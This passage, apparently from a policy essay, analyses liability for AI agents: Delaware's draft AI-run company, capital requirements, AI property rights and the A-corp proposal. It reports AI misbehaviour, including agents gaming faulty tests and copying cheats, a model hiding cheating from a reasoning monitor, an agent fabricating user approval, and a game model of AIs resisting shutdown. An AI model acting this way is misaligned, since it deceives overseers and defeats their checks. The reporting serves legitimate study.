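The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in February 2017, when it passed a resolution on robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for harm caused by robots, and a registration number for each robot. It also asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

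Only the last idea became famous. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and feared that manufacturers would use the new status to avoid liability.

The Commission never proposed such a status. A group of experts it had appointed advised in 2019 that none was needed, because the law could attribute the harm to existing people and companies. The group added that an electronic person would need its own money to pay claims, which would in effect cap victims' compensation at the amount the makers had given it. Meow's customers can already set a similar cap by choosing how much to leave in an agent's LLC.

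In October 2020 the Parliament changed course, asking in a new resolution that any reform begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU instead extended its rules on defective products to software, and its member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply them. Those rules let individuals claim from manufacturers for injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not help the packaging firm or its supplier, because neither is an individual and the rules don't cover money lost under a contract.

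## Would a company run by an AI make its owner more careful or less?

Delaware may create a legal form designed for AI, which the European Parliament decided against doing. Under a draft bill, an AI agent would manage a company that a person or another company owned. The owner would probably take less care than one who had to pay for all the harm the agent caused, but more care than one who put the agent in an ordinary LLC with $1,500 in the bank. How much more depends on a sum that the Secretary of State would set under the draft.

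The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects a legislator to introduce it in 2027. It would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax.

Quinn's example of what an AI manager can do is Luna, an agent that runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

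### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. It could carry on any lawful business except banking, and could sue and be sued. In this it resembles the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose. The draft rules out Shawn Bayern's company without members, because an AIC that loses its member would have to close. One AIC couldn't own another, so two of them couldn't own each other.

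To form an AIC for its agent PA-7, the packaging firm would apply to a committee chaired by the Secretary of State. The firm would describe its test, the risks to other people and its plan for shutting the agent down, and could ask for exemptions from particular state rules. The supervised trial programme, known as a regulatory sandbox, would run for 30 months, and each test within it could last up to 24 months.

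Only an entity such as a company may apply, so a sole trader would have to form a company first. The draft also defines a "counterparty" as an entity and allows tests only with counterparties. Read literally, that would stop AICs from trading with individual consumers, which may be unintended.

Before dealing with the supplier, the AIC would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, its registration number, the date the test ends and its owner's liability shield. The supplier would then know who it was dealing with, which it often doesn't today.

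The manager must also document every action in a signed record. This could help the firm find out why PA-7 signed a $24,000 contract. But the agent would write the record itself, and one Claude coding agent has already generated an approval that its user never gave.

Section 81-103 presumes that the AIC and its agent know any fact that the agent has stored or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. These presumptions matter because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was itself a legal wrong, so a claimant relying on that rule needs a way to show that an AI agent's act was one.

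In the packaging case, the presumption would help the supplier after the first invoice. If PA-7's memory contained the contract, the AIC would be presumed to know about the other 11 months when it paid the first $2,000, and paying would ratify the deal. The presumption could also reach very far. If a model's training data covered the Onion Futures Act, the model would be presumed to know that Claudius's onion deal was illegal, even if the Act never came up in the negotiation. The AIC could presumably offer contrary evidence, but the draft doesn't specify how much would be enough.

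The agent would have less power in court than the bill's supporters have suggested. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance software company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". Under section 81-702, however, only the member may start and pursue a lawsuit in the company's name. If the supplier delivered crushed boxes, PA-7 could refuse to pay for them, but only the firm could sue the supplier.

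### Who would owe the $24,000?

The draft makes the manager an agent of the AIC in the legal sense, a status that software lacks today. A court could then apply the ordinary rules of authority. The manager of a company that buys packaging would normally appear to have authority to order a year's supply, so the AIC would probably owe the $24,000, but the packaging firm that owns it would not.

The draft would give an owner who wanted to keep the $500 limit a new way to do so, which is to write it into the statement of purpose in the AIC's public filings. The company has power to act only within that purpose. Outsiders are deemed to know everything in the filings, and everything in the operating agreement if someone has given them a copy. If the statement read "buying packaging in single orders of up to $500", a court might treat the supplier as knowing about the limit even if it had never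 read the filings.

The state might not accept a spending limit in the statement, because the statement is supposed to describe the "nature, purpose, and scope" of the business. Sending the supplier the operating agreement would be safer. Either way, the supplier would have more reason to check than it has now.

A narrow purpose is risky for the owner, who is personally liable if it causes or allows the company to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside that purpose. A firm that ignored the first invoice might therefore lose its protection. A broad purpose would make the firm safer but would bind the AIC to more of what PA-7 signed.

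The contract could also outlast the test. If PA-7 signed in the twentieth month of a 24-month test, the supplier would still expect payment for eight more deliveries after the test ended. Where a test involves continuing duties, the draft requires the owner to keep fulfilling them or find someone else who will. The packaging firm could therefore have to pay for the boxes after all, if a court decided that the rule covered the AIC's purchases as well as its services to others.

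### An owner with little to lose

A company can't pay out more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who couldn't pay the full cost of an accident have too little reason to prevent it. He called this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose an AIC's agent controls the refrigeration in ten cold stores. Many cold stores use ammonia, which is poisonous, and a mistake by the agent could release enough to cause the neighbours $1,000,000 of harm. The chance of one such leak in a year is 10%. The owner could reduce it to 2% by spending $20,000 a year on sensors and automatic shut-off valves. For simplicity, suppose also that only the AIC is liable for a leak, and that it always has to pay if it can.

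The valves cut the average yearly cost of leaks from $100,000 (10% of $1,000,000) to $20,000. That saves $80,000 a year for $20,000, so anyone who had to pay for the leaks would buy them.

If the owner has put $100,000 into the AIC and can lose nothing else, the valves reduce its average loss only from $10,000 to $2,000. They would cost $20,000 and save $8,000, so the owner leaves them out.

| Capital the owner can lose | Average yearly loss without valves | Average yearly loss with valves | Saving | Are the valves worth $20,000 to the owner? |
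|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $250,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | It breaks even |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

Real owners also care about their reputations and about not poisoning people, so some would buy the valves anyway. The calculation shows what the law adds to those motives. Rhee (2026) similarly argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that owners have a reason to monitor an AI manager closely if they may be liable to outsiders for what it does.

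### How much capital is enough?

The draft requires every AIC to be "adequately capitalized". It must hold a minimum amount in cash or short-term securities, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. It must also be able to pay its bills on time and have "sufficient capital" for its business. The owner can't take money out if the company would then fail these tests.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no formula or lower limit for it. The owner of the cold-store company would skip the valves if the minimum were $100,000, but would buy them if it were above $250,000.

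The amount an owner must have to lose before it will pay for a precaution is the precaution's cost divided by how much it reduces the chance of a loss. For the valves, this is $20,000 divided by 8%, or $250,000. Suppose a night engineer would cost another $10,000 a year and reduce the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Hiring one would be worthwhile because it would save $15,000 on average, but the owner would do it only if it had about $667,000 to lose. A minimum that is high enough for one precaution, such as $250,000 for the valves, can therefore be far too low for another.

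Enough capital to make an owner careful may still be too little to compensate the victims. With $250,000 in the company and the valves installed, there would still be a 2% chance of a leak each year, and a leak would leave the neighbours $750,000 short.

Requiring more capital is costly because the owner could use the money elsewhere. If it could earn 8% in the owner's business but only 3% in short-term securities, locking up $250,000 would cost $12,500 a year. That is well worth paying to get valves installed that save $60,000 a year after their own cost. Raising the minimum to $1,000,000 would cost another $37,500 a year. The higher minimum would lead the owner to hire the night engineer, whose net benefit is only $5,000 a year, and would ensure that the neighbours were fully compensated, but a small business might give up rather than put up the money.

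### A duty that could cancel the shield

Under section 81-303, the owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts just because it is the owner. If the company is adequately capitalised when it acts, a victim can't hold the owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent. The owner is still liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

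But sections 81-402 and 81-403 require the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose the cold-store company has the minimum $100,000 and a court orders it to pay the neighbours $1,000,000. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need more than $1,100,000, so the neighbours, as creditors, could demand that the owner put in more than $1,000,000.

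On this reading, the liability shield would hardly protect the owner. The owner would pay the company's debt through the company, and would buy the valves because it stood to lose the full $1,000,000. If a court instead gave priority to the shield, the owner would lose only its $100,000, so it would leave the valves out. Section 81-303 supports the owner, because it rules out liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The neighbours could reply that they were enforcing a separate duty.

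A court might look for a compromise, such as a duty to make up ordinary trading losses but not to rescue the company after a disaster. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for companies to take part, so he presumably didn't mean to cancel it. The legislature should settle the point before it votes, because the answer determines whether the owner in this example installs the valves.

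The duty to add capital is also worth no more than the owner can pay. Because applicants have to be entities, the AIC's owner could be an LLC with little money of its own, though the application requires proof that the owner is adequately capitalised too. With a minimum of $100,000 for each, the two companies together could lose about $200,000. The valves would then save them $16,000 a year, still less than the valves cost. The draft also doesn't clearly require the owner to keep its own $100,000 after the committee has approved the application.

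Finally, the AIC must reimburse its owner for sums the owner pays in lawsuits because it is the owner. The draft lists exceptions, but the duty to add capital isn't among them. Read literally, the draft could let an owner who was forced to put in $1,000,000 ask the company to give it back. A court would probably refuse, but adding an exception could prevent the argument.

### Would insurance work better?

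Insurance could pay the neighbours in full without tying up $1,000,000. The draft allows an AIC to buy it but doesn't require it, and the owners who most need it are the least likely to buy it. Without insurance, an owner with $100,000 at stake and no valves loses $10,000 a year on average. Full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year without the valves. With them, it would cost at least $20,000, plus $20,000 for the valves.

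If Delaware made insurance compulsory, the effect on safety would depend on what the insurer could check. An inspector can see whether a cold store has shut-off valves, so the insurer could charge $100,000 a year without them and $20,000 with them. The owner would choose the valves, because the valves and the lower premium would together cost $40,000, which is less than the $100,000 premium.

An insurer would find it much harder to check whether someone reads the agent's plans before it carries them out. If that were the $20,000 precaution, the insurer would have to charge the same premium whether or not the owner took it. The owner would then have no financial reason to take it, and might be less careful than an uninsured owner with $500,000 at stake. Making the owner pay the first $250,000 of any claim would restore the incentive, but only if the owner had $250,000. Compulsory insurance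 therefore works best alongside a capital requirement.

The signed record of the agent's actions might help an insurer here, if the insurer could check it against something the agent didn't write. The insurer would also have to estimate the 10% chance of a leak, and existing counts of agents' misbehaviour don't give such rates. According to The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, AICs may be an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurers. An AIC would have no human directors for them to assess.

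Technical.ly, a technology news site, has published a more optimistic argument about LLCs run by AI. Businesses commonly require each other to carry liability insurance, so an AI that had to keep its company insured would have a reason to learn and obey the law. That could work for a supplier or customer who can refuse to deal with an uninsured company, but the cold stores' neighbours do no business with the company and so can't make insurance a condition.

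### One business in ten companies

An owner can also split its business into several companies to reduce how much it could lose. Suppose the cold-store company has $500,000. If all of that stays in one company, it is enough to make the owner buy the valves, because they save the owner $40,000 a year.

Now suppose the owner forms ten companies, one for each cold store, with $50,000 in each. The total capital hasn't changed, and the valves still cost $20,000, or $2,000 per store. But if there is a leak, the owner loses only the $50,000 in one company. The valves cut each store's risk of a leak from 1% to 0.2%, which saves its company an average of $400 a year. So the owner leaves out all ten sets of valves, and the neighbours of a store that leaks can recover $50,000 instead of $500,000.

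A minimum in proportion to each company's size would allow this, but one based on the worst harm a company could do would not. If each of the ten companies had to hold $250,000, the valves would save each one $2,000 a year, exactly what they cost. The owner would then gain no advantage from dividing the business, and would have to find $2,500,000 in total.

During the trial, the committee could refuse the other nine applications. The draft requires a separate application for each innovation, and ten identical refrigeration companies probably couldn't each be testing something new. Each AIC would also pay $1,000 a year in tax. The danger would be greater after the trial, because Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs from the sandbox into Delaware's permanent law if it goes well. Without a committee to refuse applications, owners could extend Meow's advice to AICs and give each agent its own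 company, and the minimum capital requirement would be the main safeguard.

### The case for a company that people can sue

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whether or not the law is ready, and that a ban would probably fail. They want victims to have a known defendant with money set aside, and officials to be able to shut down a failing company. If this activity has no legal home in the United States, they expect it to move abroad and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach also says that for the law to work when agents act, it needs, among other things, a way to identify who is responsible and to make sure that money is available.

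A known defendant would help in some of the cases that existing law handles worst. If an agent's owner dissolved, the AIC would have to close and pay its debts from whatever assets it had, and a court could appoint someone to handle this. The supplier would have a company to sue and an official to complain to, instead of a program that was still placing orders.

Warning the supplier about the shield also has some value, because the supplier could ask for payment in advance, charge more, or insist that the packaging firm guarantee the contract. It would still have to guess at the AIC's finances, because the draft gives it no right to see the accounts, and the documents the AIC sends to the state would be exempt from public records requests. A creditor may ask a court to close an AIC that has too little capital, but might not learn of the shortfall in time.

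The claim about keeping activity in the United States is weaker. To join the trial, owners have to give their names, reveal any criminal convictions, set money aside and open their records to inspection. Those conditions are unlikely to appeal to owners thinking of hiding abroad. Like a voluntary register, the trial would attract mostly careful owners, and officials might then overestimate how safe AI-run companies would be if anyone could form one.

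A careless owner can also avoid the AIC's capital requirement without going abroad, by putting its agent in an ordinary Delaware LLC, which needs no minimum capital, and naming a human as manager. Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC's liability shield to an LLC's. An owner might still choose an AIC for its possible exemptions from state rules and the greater certainty that an AI manager's decisions are valid. But unless Delaware also restricted what agents may do inside ordinary companies, the capital requirement would only make owners more careful if they chose to accept it.

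### Objections to the shield

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want a company "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability". Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, doubts that an AIC would provide the protection its owners expected. If she is right, the first criticism is weaker, because an AIC would do less to protect careless owners.

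The draft gives some support to Lipton's doubt because, besides the duty to add capital, it leaves owners liable under other laws for their own conduct. If the owner of the cold-store company negligently left out the valves, the neighbours could try to sue the owner directly.

That would change the calculation a good deal. Suppose the AIC has only $100,000, but its owner has another $900,000 and would lose it if the neighbours proved negligence. The valves would then be worth buying even if the neighbours had only a 14% chance of proving it after a leak. Jenkins's objection is therefore too strong where the owner has money and carelessness is easy to prove. It is a better objection where the owner has no other assets or nobody can tell afterwards what a careful owner would have done. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a supplier with an unpaid contract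 would gain less from this rule than an injured neighbour.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has criticised the shield as too generous and the case for it as underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

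The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects to who is behind the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial, and Norm Ai, her co-author Nay's company, leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part. Norm Ai could gain customers if companies run by AI needed compliance software. Its part in writing the bill is less clear, since the principal author, Zeberkiewicz, works for the law firm Richards Layton & Finger.

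Delaware has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new kind of company a "huge benefit" to the state. As Secretary of State, she would set the minimum capital. A low minimum would attract more companies and more fees, while much of the harm might fall on people in other states. This is a good reason to put a formula for the minimum in the bill and let someone outside her office review it, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

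### If owners had to pay for everything

One alternative is to make owners liable for all the harm their agents do. The owner of the cold-store company would then be liable for the full $1,000,000, and so would buy the valves. California's law against blaming an AI's autonomy partly does this, but Jones Walker explains that it covers only defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. An AIC's owner might answer that the company, not the owner, used the AI. Argentina's government has proposed companies that need no shareholders, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that a human would still be responsible for their debts. Ohio's bill would not allow an AI to manage a company.

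Full liability would close some businesses, and in some cases it should. Suppose the cold-store company earns $30,000 a year before it pays for valves or leaks. With valves, those two costs come to $40,000 a year on average, so a fully liable owner would lose $10,000 a year and shut the company down. An owner who could lose only $100,000 would keep it open without valves and, on average, make $20,000 a year while the neighbours bore $90,000 a year of uncompensated harm.

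If the company earned $50,000 instead, a fully liable owner would make $10,000 a year on average with the valves. Many people would still refuse, because they would also face a 2% chance each year of losing $1,000,000. The cold stores would then lose a service that was worth having. Insurance could solve this, but if the insurer added $10,000 for its costs and profit, nothing would be left for the owner.

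A business may also be worth more to its customers than it earns. If the company that earned $30,000 saved the cold stores $40,000 a year more than they paid it, it would be worth running with the valves, but under full liability its owner would still close it unless it could raise its prices. Investors who take no part in running a company are also unlikely to buy a small share of it if they could lose their homes. Legislatures introduced limited liability largely for such investors. This argument is weaker for an AIC, because it has a single owner who chooses the agent and can replace it.

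Full liability can't make people pay what they don't have, either. An owner whose only asset is $150,000 of savings can lose no more than that, however strict the law is. That owner would leave out the valves to save $12,000 a year. For owners like this, a $250,000 capital requirement would protect the neighbours better than unlimited liability, because the owner would have to find the money before the agent started work.

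## Would property and contract rights make an AI agent keep its obligations?

Making an owner lock up $250,000 before an AI agent starts work gives the owner a reason to be careful with it, but gives the agent none, because the money isn't the agent's. Some scholars propose letting AI agents own property, make contracts and sue, so that an agent that broke a promise would lose something it needed.

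Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a detailed case for giving AI systems property and contract rights. Their main worry is violent conflict between humans and future AI systems about as capable as people, which is far more serious than an unpaid invoice. But their remedy is to enforce ordinary contracts, so the argument also bears on whether an agent would pay the packaging supplier.

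### Why each side might strike first

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to do this whenever an AI's goals differ much from their own. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will prefer the replacement. The old system can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the government will probably take the owner's side, so the AI has a reason to treat humans in general as opponents.

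In their model, humans and the AI can each attack or leave the other alone. A human attack means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers show how much each side values the result.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
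| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

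The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not their exact size, and on the assumption that a side gains by attacking even when the other is peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help here, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them, but the right leads them to treat it less harshly, in effect giving it 1,500 of their 5,000. The AI would then get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left it alone.

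If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this would fail. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which is impossible. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, since keeping it leaves humans worse off and they could withdraw it later.

### Many small contracts

The two sides couldn't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. If either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that others couldn't take its earnings, and the right to claim damages from people who harmed it.

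In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Because an attack would end the trading, both sides now have a reason to keep the peace.

That sum counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that giving the future less weight would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it could mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), and attacking remains the better choice. With these payoffs, each trade would have to count for at least 99.94% as much as the last. If each trade were worth 300 instead of 3, 94% would be enough. The argument therefore works only if trade is valuable or very frequent, as well as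 long-lasting.

Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Suppose peaceful trade would be worth 6,000 to each side in total. The AI should choose trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights early, before AIs become dangerous, partly because humans would be giving something up, which would make it believable that they meant to trade.

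They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea, but it comes from people, who can't copy themselves and usually expect to live for years.

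### How much must the next deal matter?

A single sale of boxes is also a prisoner's dilemma if there is no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein assign the buyer and seller a payoff of 3 each if both perform. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If neither performs, each gets 1.

Repeated dealing can keep both sides honest even without a court. Game theorists call the cheat's payoff T (temptation), the payoff from mutual cooperation R (reward), and the payoff when neither cooperates P (punishment). Here T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The weight on the future, δ, is how much the next deal counts compared with this one. It is lower for an agent that is impatient or may not be around for the next deal.

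Suppose that after a single act of cheating neither side ever cooperates again. An agent that always cooperates gets R in every deal, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats now gets T once and P in every later deal, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the next deal has to count at least half as much as this one.

| Weight on the next deal | Total value of cooperating | Total value of cheating now | Better choice |
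|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | Cheat |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | Cooperate |

Repeated deals give both sides a reason to be honest only if neither knows in advance which deal will be the last. If both know that the 24th is the last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Nothing they do in the 23rd can then affect the 24th, so they have no reason to be honest in the 23rd either, and so on back to the first. An agent in Delaware's proposed trial, where each test ends within 24 months, might face this problem if it didn't expect to trade afterwards.

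An effective court gives the parties a reason to be honest even if they expect no further deals with each other. In Salib and Goldstein's model, enforceable contracts reduce the payoff for cheating from 5 to 2, below the 3 for honesty, because the court makes the cheat pay and there are legal costs.

But the court has to be able to collect. If it succeeded only half the time, cheating would be worth 3.5 on average, which is still more than the agent would get by keeping the contract. To remove the incentive to cheat, the court would need to succeed at least two-thirds of the time. A right to make contracts therefore does little for the supplier unless the agent has property a court can find.

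### Agents that vanish or copy themselves

An agent that will exist for only one evening has no future deal to lose by cheating. If an agent has a 40% chance of still running when the next order comes, the weight it gives that order can't be more than 0.4, so with these payoffs it gains more by cheating.

If suppliers trust every new name at once, an agent that keeps changing its name can get 5 from each deal instead of 3, however patient it is. A 25% chance of being recognised is enough to make honesty at least as good as cheating for an agent that gives the next deal a weight of 0.8, but for an agent with a weight of 0.5, recognition would have to be certain.

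Copying can also leave one agent with the money and another with the debt. Suppose PA-7 owns $24,000, owes the same amount to the supplier, and gives all its money to a copy called PA-8. The supplier sues PA-7 and collects nothing. Courts can often reverse a transfer that a debtor makes to avoid paying, but they would have to find PA-8 first. PA-7 would have a reason to do this only if it was content for its copy to succeed in its place, as Anna was with her twin Betty.

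Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, because many cooperating copies could upset the incentives that property and contract rights are meant to create. But denying an agent that right doesn't remove its ability to copy itself. The law also needs a party that will still exist when the supplier's invoice arrives, whatever has happened to the agent.

### The A-corp, step by step

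The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that Arbel and colleagues propose is meant to be that party. For the packaging firm, it would work like this:

1. The firm's owner registers an A-corp, puts money into it and discloses who owns it. Any later change of ownership must go on public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the A-corp's master key, with which it can spend money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits for the company.
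3. The manager gives PA-7 a digital certificate for packaging orders of up to $500, valid until Friday. It gives another agent permission to compare prices but not to spend anything.
4. PA-7 presents the certificate with each order, and the supplier's software checks it against a public register.
5. If the order is valid, the A-corp owes the money. If it doesn't pay, the supplier can sue it, and a court can seize its property.
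6. If something goes wrong, investigators can follow the certificate back to the manager's key and from there to the human owner.

The supplier's software would reject the $24,000 contract, and the supplier couldn't rely on apparent authority, because an A-corp isn't bound without a valid certificate. In return, if a contract did carry a valid certificate, the A-corp couldn't deny it by arguing that PA-7 had gone beyond its job. This would replace most arguments about authority with a check that takes less than a second.

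The rule makes the A-corp liable for its own manager's mistakes. If the manager gave PA-7 a limit of $50,000 instead of $500, the A-corp would owe the $24,000. It would also owe the money if a hidden message on the supplier's website persuaded the manager to approve the contract, unless another rule, such as the law on fraud, released it.

### Why scarce resources might make agents stable

Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to take care of the master key because of what they call the resource constraint. Whatever its goal, an AI needs computing power, and usually money, electricity and permissions such as licences. If these belong to the A-corp and a court takes them away, the AIs running it can do less, and if the A-corp can't pay for computing, they can't do anything.

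An AI manager therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. In one example, one copy of Claude holds the master key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The Copenhagen copy might divert the money to its own trip, so the Istanbul copy could start by letting it look up the price of a car to the airport, and allow it to do more if that goes well. It could also reward the Copenhagen copy with some of the A-corp's computing power to use for its own purposes.

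Some managers will trust the wrong AI. If two AIs with conflicting goals both had full control of the same A-corp, each would rush to spend the company's money before the other did, and the A-corp would soon go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to remove such companies, leaving those whose AIs work together well enough for the company to behave like one agent with lasting goals. Courts could then fine a surviving company without knowing how many AIs were inside it, which would avoid the hard problem of thick identity.

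This mechanism is plausible, but competition rewards companies for making money, whether or not they keep their promises. Suppose an A-corp that breaks a $24,000 contract is successfully sued for that amount only one time in three. A-corps that break such contracts will on average grow faster than those that keep them, unless other suppliers hear about the breaches and stop dealing with the A-corps responsible. Suppliers also lose money during the selection process, because each company that fails leaves them with unpaid debts.

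The plan for AI rights would let an AI own its earnings, but an A-corp belongs to a human, who can take out the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disliked the AI's goals might withdraw everything and close the company, though they think the owner of a successful company might let the AI keep a kind of salary. An AI manager that expects to lose the money anyway has less reason to protect it from a lawsuit. Most of the incentive to keep the contract would then come from the owner, who can lose only what is in the company.

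### Why its authors would make it compulsory

Suppliers might prefer to deal with A-corps because they could check who was paying and sue if they weren't paid. Arbel and colleagues think this would persuade some owners to use A-corps, but too few, and give four reasons.

Some victims never choose to deal with an AI agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Some agents will present false certificates. Some customers want anonymity as much as the agent does, for example when laundering money or buying something illegal. Some businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and might lose them a sale.

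The A-corp proposal would therefore eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps whenever they do something economically significant, and businesses to check their certificates. A business that didn't check might share liability for any resulting harm. An agent without an A-corp could not use banks or other legitimate financial services, and anyone who used a false certificate could face criminal charges. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare, driving and critical infrastructure.

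Compulsion would help the pedestrian most, because an identifiable company would own the car's AI and have some money. Like a ban on unregistered agents, it would do less about agents that pose as human customers.

### Do AI agents respond to penalties?

The argument assumes that AI agents change their behaviour when the consequences change. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation of how language models respond to legal incentives and invite sceptics to try it, but their article reports no results from it. Experiments on cheating provide some indirect evidence.

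*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass by writing code that tricked the test, which its instructions forbade, or it could submit honest code or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

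Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

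In Vaid's experiments, many agents shown a mistake learned the method and ignored the judgement that it was wrong. This is a problem for the idea that competition will produce law-abiding A-corps, because Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to learn from each other's mistakes. If agents could read about an A-corp that had lost a lawsuit over a trick for avoiding its debts, some might copy the trick.

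But a rejection is a much weaker penalty than a fine. The agents owned nothing and lost nothing when a check rejected their work. In the team experiments, honest code also failed the faulty test and was recorded as rejected, so an agent may have seen little to lose by cheating. The results show that announcing a violation isn't enough to stop it spreading, but they don't show whether taking $24,000 from the violator would be.

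One comparison comes closer to testing whether agents respond to incentives. When the instructions told single agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated (6%). The agents may have been responding to what would earn a pass, and the case for A-corps depends on agents responding to incentives in this way. Vaid suggests that they took the sentence as permission. A fine would deter an agent that weighs consequences, but it might do less to deter one that looks for signs of what is allowed.

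Penalties can also teach AI models to hide misconduct. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning, and training penalised any signs of cheating the monitor found. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its intention. Although this was a penalty during training and not a fine on a working agent, an A-corp that pays only for the violations a court discovers has a similar reason to conceal its violations.

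Warnings from other agents worked better than rejections. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one instance of cheating with no warning. When an honest teammate gave a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings only two did. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labelled the cheating as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. An early warning, which takes almost no effort, might therefore prevent more violations than a judgment months later.

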